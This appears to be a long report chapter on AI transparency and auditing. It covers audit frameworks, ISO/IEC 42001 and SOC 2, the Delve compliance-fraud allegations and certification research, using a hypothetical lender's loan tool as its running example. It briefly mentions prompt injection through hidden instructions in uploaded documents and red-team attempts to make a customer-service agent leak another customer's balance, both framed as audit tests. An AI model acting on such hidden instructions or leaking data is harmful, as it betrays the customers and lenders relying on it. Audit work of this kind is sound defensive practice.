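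An explanation has the narrowest audience. If the lender's letter gives high existing debts as the main reason for a refusal, the applicant can check the debt figure and have it corrected if it is wrong. But she has to trust that the stated reason was the real one. When a language model writes out its reasons, it generates more text, which may not match the process that led to the recommendation.

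### All the records and no criteria

Suppose the lender discloses much more than any of these organisations. It publishes every log and internal policy, with applicants' names removed, but never states what performance it would count as acceptable. Readers could examine the records, but they couldn't tell whether the system had met the lender's own standard.

She can count refusals, see how often underwriters overrule the tool, and compare the logs with the policies. If the credit policy requires an underwriter to open every low-scoring file, and the logs show 212 such files that nobody opened, the lender has broken its own rule. The policies therefore give her some criteria, although mostly for judging the conduct of staff.

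Logs alone cannot settle whether a tool is fair. Suppose they show that it refuses 38 per cent of applicants under 30 and 22 per cent of older ones, but that in both age groups it refuses 10 per cent of people with low debts and 50 per cent of people with high debts. The overall rates differ because 70 per cent of the younger applicants have high debts, compared with 30 per cent of the older ones (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, while 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22). One reader concludes that the tool puts young people at a disadvantage, and another that it treats people with similar debts alike. Both have read the logs correctly, but they disagree about which comparison matters, and publishing more logs would not resolve that.

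A law on age discrimination might settle which comparison to use. Otherwise the lender can wait for the results and choose the comparison that makes it look best. If it had promised in advance that refusal rates for the two age groups would differ by no more than ten percentage points, the same logs would show that it had failed. Readers could still argue that it was the wrong promise, but they would have a specific commitment to argue about.

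Even then, the reader would have to trust the lender to publish everything. She could look for gaps in the dates or file numbers, but if the lender had never logged certain cases, the log would still look complete.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can govern it, and list ten ways this assumption can fail. Disclosure may achieve nothing if its readers have no power to act. An organisation can release so much that the important records are hard to find. Individuals are left to find and interpret them, and may lack the time or training. People can look at code and data without understanding how the system behaves, and the system may have changed by the time they do. Ananny and Crawford recommend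 examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software around an algorithm, instead of only looking inside it.

New York's experience supports their point about power. The Comptroller found that the city had no formal process for handling the public's concerns about its AI, so residents had no established place to report a problem they found in the inventory. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to create such a process. The law required the city to set up the office by June 2026, but City & State reported that in July City Hall could say only that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. At state level, Zou asked the Department of Motor Vehicles about its unlisted facial recognition and received no reply.

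Their argument also casts doubt on public trust as a measure of success. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the British government evaluated in March 2026 how well ATRS records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in them. Understanding is a sensible aim, but trust is riskier because a well-written record could reassure people about a tool that works badly.

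Defenders of disclosure can reply that it makes outside checking possible. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Zou that nobody can properly evaluate the benefits or risks of government AI without knowing where agencies use it. Before the state published its inventory, for example, critics could complain only about secrecy. The inventory was incomplete, but it allowed a journalist to compare it with the contract records and name specific omissions.

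This reply is right about what disclosure contributes, but it doesn't show that disclosure is sufficient or always necessary. Buolamwini and Gebru found errors in commercial face-analysis software without waiting for the companies to publish anything, because the products were on sale and they could test them directly. Nobody outside the lender can test its loan tool this way, and people cannot ask to test a system they have never heard of. Disclosure therefore matters most for systems used inside organisations, where Ananny and Crawford's worry about readers without power is also most serious.

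### What disclosure costs

Companies' reasons for secrecy are most often commercial. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, that developers see details of their computing power as a competitive secret because they spend so much on it, and that disclosing a model's risks could lead customers to sue. Yet IBM earned all 34 points for information about data, labour and computing power, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. IBM may have less to lose than others, since the companies that disclose least about computing power are the ones whose models probably used the most. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding a version number or an error rate, because neither would do much to help a competitor copy the product.

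Privacy limits the publication of logs in particular. Removing names from the lender's files might not protect its applicants, because few people share the same postcode, income and date of application. The lender could publish totals instead, but readers would then have to trust its arithmetic and its choice of categories.

Security is harder to assess from outside, because an organisation may be unable to explain a danger without adding to it. New York State lets agencies ask to keep a tool off the public inventory for privacy or safety reasons. The head of its technology office acknowledged that the list seemed short, but did not know whether these requests were the reason. Publishing the number of withheld tools would show readers how much was missing while revealing very little about any of them. Some security information is safer to publish than companies tend to assume. Eight of the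 13 developers in Wan and colleagues' index described how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for silence on other matters.

Disclosure can also help people to game a system. If the lender announces that it marks down anyone with more than three credit applications in 90 days, some people will wait until day 91, and they will look safer without being more likely to repay. If it announces that it marks down high debts, some will pay them off, which makes them better borrowers. So publishing a factor does little harm when the easiest way to improve one's score is to become a better borrower. Fraud checks are a clear case for secrecy, because a fraudster who knows that the software flags claims above £5,000 will claim £4,900.

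The risks of disclosure depend mostly on who receives the information. The lender could show an auditor its raw logs and fraud thresholds in confidence, which is far less risky than publishing them. Everyone else would then have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

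## What an AI audit examines

An AI audit has roughly eight steps. The auditor agrees on the audit's purpose and readers, sets the scope and criteria, lists the systems, gathers evidence, tests that evidence, grades the findings, reports them, and later checks whether anyone acted on them. An error at any one step can make the result misleading.

### The steps of an audit

The purpose comes first because different readers need different audits. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system or organisation with existing standards, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. A regulator that wants to know whether the consumer lender's refusals are legal needs a compliance audit. A board considering using the loan tool for mortgages as well would probably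 learn more from a risk audit. Without criteria, though, a risk audit is closer to an impact assessment and ends without a verdict. The lender could still truthfully advertise that an outside firm had examined its tool, and many customers would assume the tool had passed.

An audit's scope can leave out the systems that its readers care about most. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, with their consent. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*, the audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, so an employer that screens CVs with a language model can learn little about its own tool from the findings. Audits can also use badly chosen criteria. If a lender's only criterion is that its tool should agree with past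 underwriters, the tool can pass by repeating their mistakes.

The auditor then needs a list of the systems within the scope. When the Australian National Audit Office examined how the country's tax office governs AI, it reported that 43 models built by the tax office were in use in May 2024. That count leaves out bought software, so the auditor should also look at contracts and suppliers. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that relied on Anthropic's Claude, lost its access without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. An auditor who had listed only Belo's own software would have missed this risk.

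Audit evidence includes documents, interviews, logs and test results, and much of it may be hard to find. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) warns that documents are sometimes missing or scattered among teams. It suggests that internal auditors can require the team to write the missing documents, or write them themselves. This helps the next auditor, but a memo written months after a decision shows only what people remember or wish they had done. The auditor should at least record when each document was written.

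Testing the evidence means checking that it is true and that it supports the claim. Lam and colleagues suggest examining official messages or watching staff repeat a calculation. If the lender says underwriters review every low-scoring file, the auditor could pick 50 of those files and check how long each stayed open. Reviews that lasted four seconds would show that the control was not working. A common mistake is to test only part of the system. Davis and colleagues cite a published audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, which measured only the models' performance. Those results cannot show how doctors would use the systems' answers.

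Auditors grade findings because some matter much more than others. Raji and colleagues combine the likelihood of a failure with its severity to rate the risk high, mid or low. These ratings take judgement. For example, ANAO found that 74 per cent of the tax office's models in use in August 2024 had no completed data ethics assessment. This is a clear failure to follow a process, but it does not show whether any model treated taxpayers badly. A missing assessment would matter much less for a model that sorts internal mail than for one that selects people for investigation.

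Lam and colleagues want the published report to show whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They also recommend stating what was out of scope and how strong the assurance is. The organisation may read a draft to correct factual errors, which is sensible but also lets it press for gentler wording. Readers may still misunderstand the result, because AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent to the four types of opinion in financial auditing, which have settled meanings. A "pass" may therefore mean less from one firm than from another.

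The last step of an audit is to return and check whether the faults have been fixed. The ICO's auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the National Law Review, and found faults that included a lack of accuracy testing. ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation. The Australian tax office agreed in full to all seven of ANAO's recommendations (ATO, 2025). These included reviewing its risk controls and making clearer who is accountable, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian tax agency to implement audit report’s recommendations on AI governance* (2025). The organisations' replies are promises, and partial acceptance might leave out the most important part of a recommendation. Someone has to repeat the test that revealed a fault to find out whether it is still there.

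### What auditors look at

An auditor could examine nine aspects of the lender's loan tool. The last column of the table shows whether the evidence concerns process or behaviour.

| Object | Typical question | Evidence that answers it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and responsibility | Who has the authority to switch the tool off? | Job descriptions, committee minutes, interviews | Process |
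| Purpose and suitability | What problem did the lender buy the tool to solve, and did it consider alternatives? | Business case, notes of meetings with underwriters | Process |
| Data | Do the records used to build the tool resemble the lender's own applicants? | Description of where the data came from, a sample of the records | Process |
| Model | How often is the model wrong about cases it has not seen before? | Test results on applications kept out of its training | Behaviour |
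| Application around the model | Does the right income figure reach the model, and does the recommendation reach the right file? | Dummy applications run through the whole system | Behaviour |
| Human oversight | Do underwriters catch bad recommendations? | Written review rules; records of overrides | Both |
| Outcomes for affected people | Do similar applicants get similar decisions? | Decisions by group, results of appeals | Behaviour |
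| Security | Can an applicant change the result by hiding instructions in an uploaded document? | Access rules; attempted attacks | Both |
| Monitoring and incident handling | Would anyone notice if refusals doubled overnight, and what would they do? | Incident plan; alert records, a rehearsed shutdown | Both |

Where the table lists "both", the process evidence shows what should happen and the behavioural evidence shows whether it does. For example, the written rules might require underwriters to question the tool, while the records show that they have overruled it twice in 9,000 cases. That could mean the tool is excellent or that nobody is really checking it. The auditor could find out which by giving underwriters some files where the tool's recommendation is known to be wrong.

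The data row counts as process even when the auditor inspects the records directly. Records from the wrong country are a good reason to expect errors, but do not show how many the tool makes or whom they affect.

The application around the model has its own row because failures often arise where parts meet. Davis and colleagues sort these meeting points into three types. The first is between components of one system, as when the lender's database sends income in the wrong format. The second is between the system and its surroundings, as when underwriters misread a score. The third is between two AI systems, as when a language model summarises bank statements for a separate credit-scoring model.

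Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues name two main contributors: Boeing put updated control software into service without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

AI auditors seem to give these connections too little attention. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated the wider system as central to an audit. Forty of these assessed technical performance, but only six assessed whether the connected parts were compatible, and only four assessed whether someone had clear authority over decisions and used it. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses more recent work on AI agents, where connections to other software matter even more.

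### How three earlier frameworks differ

Published audit frameworks differ mainly in who does the audit, when, and against which criteria. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed one for a company's own staff to use before a product's launch. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and consider whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they identify and interview the people involved, and begin a list of foreseeable failures, using a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis.
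3. Artifact collection: they gather documents such as model cards and check for gaps.
4. Testing: they try to make the listed failures happen.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's declared AI principles and draw up a repair plan with the engineers.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages of an audit with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its documents show that only 22.1 per cent of the people in the training photographs are over 46, and tests show that it works worse for some groups. The company could retrain it on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger. The other screens for child abuse. False alarms could separate families and missed cases could lead to children's deaths, so the company might cancel the project.

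The main advantage of an internal audit is that it can stop a product before it harms anyone. Internal auditors can also see training data and early versions of a model that outsiders usually cannot. But they share an interest with the people they audit, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, and they judge the product against principles their employer wrote. The framework also does not specify how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, so two careful auditors could run the same test and disagree about whether to launch.

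Mökander and colleagues designed their framework for language models, which one company develops and many others build on. They want outside auditors to work at three levels. A governance audit examines how the developer manages its work. A model audit examines the model's abilities and limitations before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether it is legal and how it affects people over time. The findings at each level inform the others. If a model audit found that the language model behind the loan tool was poor at arithmetic, the application auditor would check whether the tool relied on it to add up debts. Logs from the loan tool would help the developer improve the model.

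The levels also help show which questions an auditor can answer at each one. What counts as unlawful discrimination depends on the country and the use, so a model audit cannot determine whether the lender discriminates unlawfully. *Auditing large language models* makes the same point about truthfulness. A standard test scores a model on 817 questions across 38 subjects, but a high score does not mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

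This framework has a significant gap for organisations that use AI. It recommends governance audits for the companies that develop language models, but not for those that build applications on the models, because there are too many application builders to audit in practice. An application auditor would check that the lender had monitoring plans and procedures for failures, but nobody would routinely examine its credit committee or how it divides responsibility for the tool.

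The criterion audit by Lam and colleagues starts from the requirements of a law or standard. An outside auditor learns about the system, reviews and verifies the documents the organisation submits, publishes a report and issues a certificate stating the outcome. The audit is modelled on financial auditing, in which a company prepares its own accounts and an auditor checks them. In the version Lam and colleagues prefer, the organisation likewise tests its own AI and the auditor checks the quality of those tests.

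They argue that reviewing an organisation's own tests is cheaper when it has many systems, and that auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. They accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. This is a large concession, because an auditor who only reviews the lender's tests will struggle to find a fault that the lender did not look for. All the authors work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in a method that handles many systems cheaply.

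Lam and colleagues' criteria for audits under New York City's hiring law show how the parts of an audit can support each other. The only analysis the law explicitly requires is a comparison of how a hiring tool treats different groups of candidates. They wrote eight criteria for that comparison and added three on governance and three on risk assessment. If the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the comparison accounts for who appears on that page. A comparison that counts everyone on the list as selected could miss the main source of unfairness.

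### A worked example

Kim and colleagues offer a fourth framework, which they tried on real systems. Like Lam and colleagues, they intend it for outside assessors, and like Raji and colleagues, they cover a system's whole life, starting with the decision to build it. They drew their criteria from earlier research and their own experience rather than from one law or one company's principles. The framework has four tools.

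The first is a responsibility matrix. The assessor identifies the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (the individuals who put the system into service), end-users and affected communities. The matrix records how closely each role was involved at each stage of the system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system in use. At the lender, the matrix might show that underwriters were not involved before launch. The assessor would then know to ask who had checked that the tool suited their work.

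An interview protocol has questions for each role and stage. Leaders explain what would make them shut the system down, deployers explain how they would know when to return to an earlier version, and end-users explain how they use its output to make decisions. Affected people answer more general questions, such as how the model could affect them. The assessor should also collect data, source code, models and documents.

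The assessor uses the answers and documents to fill in a maturity matrix of 41 topics, each with one grade for process and another for outcomes. The grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One topic is what happens if the system causes harm. A team that has planned its response to enough different situations earns the top process grade. If the team has a procedure for withdrawing the model but has never tested that procedure, the outcome grade may be only basic.

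Some of the outcome grades depend on whether staff documented the results of a stage, or whether the team used the suggestions it received, rather than on how the system behaves. A good outcome grade on these topics is therefore still process evidence.

The fourth tool is a report template. It lists the system, the date, the people interviewed, the material reviewed and all 82 grades. It also gives an overall rating from 1 to 4, based on the worst result. If the assessor lacks the access needed to grade a topic, the rating is 1. Otherwise, the rating is 2 if any grade is lagging, 3 if the lowest grade is basic, and 4 if every grade is intermediate or higher. The recommendations for each topic come from the matrix's description of the next grade up.

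This rule prevents many good grades from hiding one dangerous fault, but it also hides how widespread the faults are. Suppose the lender earns 81 industry-leading grades but gets one lagging grade because nobody documented the monitoring stage. Its overall rating is 2, the same as that of a lender with 82 lagging grades. A board that reads only the overall rating could not tell whether the tool has one gap in its documentation or lags on every measure.

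### What the trials and expert interviews found

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first system, used in a private firm, tagged business documents so that other software could process them. The firm had already abandoned it. Four employees gave interviews; between them, they had worked as leaders, designers, developers and deployers.

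The interviewees described a project that went wrong at the start. Senior people wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. The team did not consult the intended users enough, and one designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessment at the planning stage could have made the failure less costly. That is plausible, but the interviewees knew how the project had ended, which made its early mistakes easier to see.

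The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. Seven people took part, including three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but could not get it. Knowledge had been lost as three successive teams worked on the system, and one participant found it hard to remember the early stages. The same person found some questions far removed from their normal work, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. Nobody from the affected communities took part in either trial, so the questions written for them remain untested.

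A review of the models alone would have missed most of these useful findings, but they are weak evidence for the framework itself. Kim and colleagues designed the maturity matrix partly from the first set of interviews and then applied it to the same system, so the trial was not an independent test. They also did not compare the framework with a simpler method, such as having an experienced manager spend an afternoon talking to the same four employees, which might also have shown that nobody wanted the tool.

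The six experts came from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit organisation. The researchers found them through professional contacts, gave each a short presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions. Most thought it was sound and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. One particularly liked that it included both process and outcomes, because people in the field often argue about which to examine.

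The experts' criticisms are more informative than their praise. Some wanted changes for organisations that buy their models from outside, such as a separate role for the people who integrate them. Under the current framework, a lender that rents a language model would have to answer questions about training decisions it never made. One expert found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Several warned that assessors might judge the same evidence differently, and one added that errors could be severe if the system was risky. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Both the praise and the criticism are predictions, because the experts were commenting on a presentation of the framework and had not used it.

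Kim and colleagues rely on the widely accepted premise that how people design and manage a system affects how it behaves. They acknowledge that they do not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, and say that proof would require long-term studies in several fields. The trials could not provide even preliminary evidence of this, because the researchers collected no data, performance results or project documents from either system. They learned how people said they had built and managed the two tools, but had no independent evidence of how well either one worked.

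## Documented process: what a governance audit or certificate establishes

An auditor who examines a process asks whether the organisation's rules would work if people followed them, and whether people did follow them. Accountants call the first question suitability of design and the second operating effectiveness. A process can fail one test and pass the other, because people may ignore a sensible rule or obey a useless one.

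### One control, checked twice

Suppose the consumer lender's policy requires the chief risk officer to approve each new AI use in writing before it starts. The auditor reads the policy, asks what failure it is meant to prevent, and follows one real request from the first email to the launch.

This may be enough to find faults in the design. The policy doesn't define "new", so nobody knows whether it applies when the lender extends its loan tool to mortgages, or when a supplier adds an AI feature to software that staff already use. The request form has no space for test results, so the officer approves tools with little evidence. A team can also start using a tool without submitting the form. The lender could fix that last fault by telling its IT staff not to connect any tool without an approval number.

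The auditor needs records from a period, such as a year, to find out whether the control operated. The lender's register lists 60 new AI uses. The auditor first compares it with invoices and the list of software connected to the customer database to find missing entries. Two tools that the marketing team bought on a company card are missing from the register, and both are exceptions (cases in which the control failed).

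The auditor then draws 25 of the 60 at random and looks for an approval dated before each launch. Twenty-two are in order. In two cases the approval came after the launch, and in one a deputy signed without authority. The auditor learns that all three happened while the officer was on leave. The policy names no stand-in, so these failures are partly due to another fault in the design.

A clean sample would have been reassuring but not conclusive. If six of the 60 uses lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all six only about 3 per cent of the time. If three lacked one, the sample would miss all three about 19 per cent of the time.

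Even if all 60 approvals were in order, they would show only that the right person signed in time. The auditor can learn a little more by checking whether the signer received test results and has ever refused a request for approval. But the approval for the loan tool would look the same whether 5 per cent or 25 per cent of the tool's loan refusals were wrong.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies this kind of checking to everything an organisation does to manage AI. It covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop or sell it, so the lender and its supplier could each be certified.

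The standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also monitor how well these arrangements work, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and the information that users receive. An organisation can leave out some controls if it justifies this in writing.

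Some of the controls require the organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and what criteria it will apply. The standard doesn't supply the criteria, so one lender could allow 5 per cent of refusals to be wrong and another 15 per cent, and both could be certified.

A management-system certificate is an outside body's statement that an organisation's way of managing AI meets a standard such as this one. The certifier first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether the organisation follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The organisation must correct major failures before the certifier issues the certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones, so a certified organisation may still have known faults.

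ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, who must already follow the general rules for certifying management systems. It adds requirements on what audit teams need to know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. These should make it harder for someone who knows only information security to approve a complicated set of AI systems after a brief audit. The standard does not require certifiers to measure how accurate those systems are.

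The general rules also forbid a certified organisation from using the certification mark in a way that suggests its product conforms. The supplier may advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it may not call the loan tool "ISO-certified". Customers who see the mark on a website may miss the distinction.

### What SOC 2 reports cover

American software companies more often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

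A Type 1 report covers how controls are designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often three to twelve months. For the approval rule, the Type 1 auditor would examine the policy and the request form, and the Type 2 auditor would also draw the sample of 25.

A Type 2 report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. An auditor who thinks the supplier met the criteria can give a clean overall opinion even when some tests found exceptions, so a customer who reads only the opinion would miss those exceptions.

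| Clean result | What it asserts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Within the stated scope, the organisation's way of managing AI met the standard when the certifier examined it | How well any particular system performs |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | On one date, the supplier had described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably | Whether anybody followed the controls |
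| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls also operated effectively during the stated period | What happened afterwards, and any optional subject the supplier did not choose |

None of the three includes any claim about how often an AI system is wrong. A report on processing integrity comes closest, since its auditor tests the controls meant to keep processing accurate. For the loan tool, these might include a check that the applicant's income reaches the model correctly, but the model could still produce a bad result from the correct income. Similarly, a lender certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may have set a target for wrongful refusals. The certifier would check that somebody measures them and responds when the lender misses the target, but the certificate wouldn't give the number of wrongful refusals.

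### Adding tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sets standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The offering goes beyond controls by pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard, which includes technical tests of agents. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

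AIUC-1 calls for outside testers to try every few months to make an agent produce harmful or invented answers, or misuse the software it is connected to. If the lender had an agent that answered customers' questions, a tester might pose as one customer and try to get the agent to reveal another customer's balance. A SOC 2 auditor would more typically check that the lender restricts access to balances and reviews who has it.

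The combination is an improvement because it gives a buyer behavioural evidence as well as process evidence. "Comprehensive" is still a marketing term, though. A certificate reports only that the agent passed the tests, and a buyer would learn more from the number of attacks attempted, the number that succeeded and the version of the agent tested.

### The allegations against Delve

All these results depend on an auditor having done the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of arranging for hundreds of customers to receive reports without a real audit. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever they received. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026)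 reports that the author is a former client, that Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million, and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed it from its directory. Delve denies the allegations.

In a SOC 2 report, the supplier describes its system and lists its controls, but the auditor must design the tests and write the conclusions. DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports. The author counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Another sentence appeared in 492, with the same grammatical mistake each time.

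Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* replies that most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards, so overlapping language is normal. This is a fair answer, at least for the descriptions of the controls, because companies that adopt the same controls from the same template will describe them in the same words.

It is a much weaker answer to what DeepDelver found in the test results. All 259 of the Type 2 reports had identical conclusions, including one sentence with a missing word. All 259 stated that nobody could test how the company announces changes in key staff, because no significant changes had occurred. If 95 per cent of companies had no such change during the period a report covers, the chance that 259 unrelated companies all had none would be less than one in 500,000. Every report also stated that the requirement to have cybersecurity insurance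 could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, although an auditor could have checked it by asking to see the policy.

The files may have been drafts, which would be an innocent explanation. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them drafts in an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces. Delve says that it provides a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. If so, the identical conclusions might have been placeholders. DeepDelver objects that some drafts contained conclusions before the customer had described its business, and alleges that audit firms signed the same template. Conclusions written that early could still be placeholders. The allegation about the signed template would be decisive if true, and someone with access to the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could check it.

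Delve and DeepDelver agree that Delve supplied ready-made board minutes and policies, but they dispute whether these were invented evidence. Delve calls them templates that customers are responsible for correcting. DeepDelver says that customers could accept them with a click and that the minutes described meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also says that Delve marked training, background checks and device security as complete for employees who had done none of them, which is harder to explain as the use of templates.

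DeepDelver is not a neutral source. They admit that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to its customers. The admission is believable because it is embarrassing, but it also means that some of the fault lay with Delve's customers. Kaushik says in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, stole the data and used it in a smear campaign with fabricated claims and selected screenshots. However, if the files are genuine, the way they leaked does not change what they contain.

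In the same statement, Delve conceded that it "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted any automation involved in audit work. It has also offered customers free repeat audits by accredited firms. These steps suggest that something was wrong with the audits, but they are not an admission of fraud. Inc. reported that three customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, were moving to rival platforms.

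Delve is also a defendant in a class action in a federal court in Texas. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package. The victims included Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and a security certificate through Delve. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, an amended complaint of 5 April 2026 alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. The site noted that month that the claims were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. Mercor was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that an honest audit would have prevented the attack, since a company can pass one and still have its passwords stolen.

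Whatever a court decides, buyers had some warning signs. DeepDelver's company negotiated a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security specialists). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone on the test, it would have paid for the specialists at only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan. Some of the company's own customers accepted the resulting report without opening it. In *Rubber-Stamp Audits*, Kelly (2026) treats cheap SOC reports as a wider problem and urges boards to question them.

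IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests that companies ask whether their auditor designed the tests, pick five to ten controls at random, and look for the evidence themselves. The lender could ask its supplier to do the same. If the report says that managers review access to customer data every quarter, the supplier should be able to produce the last review within a day or two.

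### Whether certificates predict results

Even an honestly awarded certificate might give a buyer no information about results. Researchers have studied this for older standards on workplace safety, pollution and quality. A certificate can predict good results because well-run organisations are more likely to seek one, or because the work of getting certified improves them. Either way, it helps a buyer choose between suppliers. A government considering making certificates compulsory needs the work of certification to improve organisations, because once they all have certificates, a certificate no longer distinguishes the well-run ones.

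Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tested both explanations in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024). They matched certifiers' records for OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001, with American government data on injuries. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others. After certification, their number fell by about 20 per cent relative to similar workplaces. Both explanations therefore seem to be right for this standard.

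The results for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, are less consistent. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After adjusting statistically for the kind of facility that seeks certification, they still found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. But Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec month by month and found that certification did not reduce the solids they discharged in their waste water.

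Levine and Toffel studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). They matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, for a total of nearly 1,000 companies. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study did not measure what a customer would most like to know, whether the companies' products had fewer defects.

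Outside checking may matter a good deal. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies promised to follow a code of good management, at a time when no outsider verified that they did. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

Together, these studies make a certificate reasonable but modest evidence. A 20 per cent reduction is an average, and some certified workplaces are still dangerous. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to AI. Researchers could compare certified and uncertified sites because governments collect figures on injuries and emissions, but nobody collects figures on wrongful refusals by loan tools, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent to have a long record. If certification improves safety partly because managers can count injuries and see whether they are falling, it may be less effective against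 faults that nobody counts.

### What process evidence adds to tests

Process evidence has many limits, but it covers some of the gaps in testing, so even a buyer who would rather test the system has reason to review it.

Suppose the loan tool misreads a figure once in 100,000 applications and recommends lending £400,000 to someone who asked for £4,000. A test on 3,000 applications has only about a 3 per cent chance of including such a case. But an auditor can establish that the lender's payment software blocks any loan above £25,000 until a second person signs, and can check who has permission to change that limit. The lender then has some protection against the error, even if it doesn't know how often the error occurs or that it exists.

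This works only if the control is effective when the rare event happens. A plan for withdrawing a faulty tool may go unused for years, leaving the auditor no real case to sample. The claim in the Delve files that a control "could not be tested" would be proper for a single honest company that had had no incidents. Its customers still wouldn't know whether the plan worked, which is a good reason to ask for a rehearsal.

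Process evidence also helps predict how the lender will handle future versions of a system, which a test of the current version cannot do. If the lender requires each new version to pass the same tests before staff switch to it, and a year of records shows that staff followed this rule through four updates, there is some reason to expect that they will follow it for the fifth. This forecast is uncertain because staff can change.

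Finally, people need some things from an organisation that testing its software cannot assess. An applicant who thinks she was wrongly refused a loan, for example, needs somebody with the authority to reverse the decision. An auditor can find out whether the organisation has such a person, how long appeals take and whether any have succeeded.

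## Verified behaviour: testing the system as deployed

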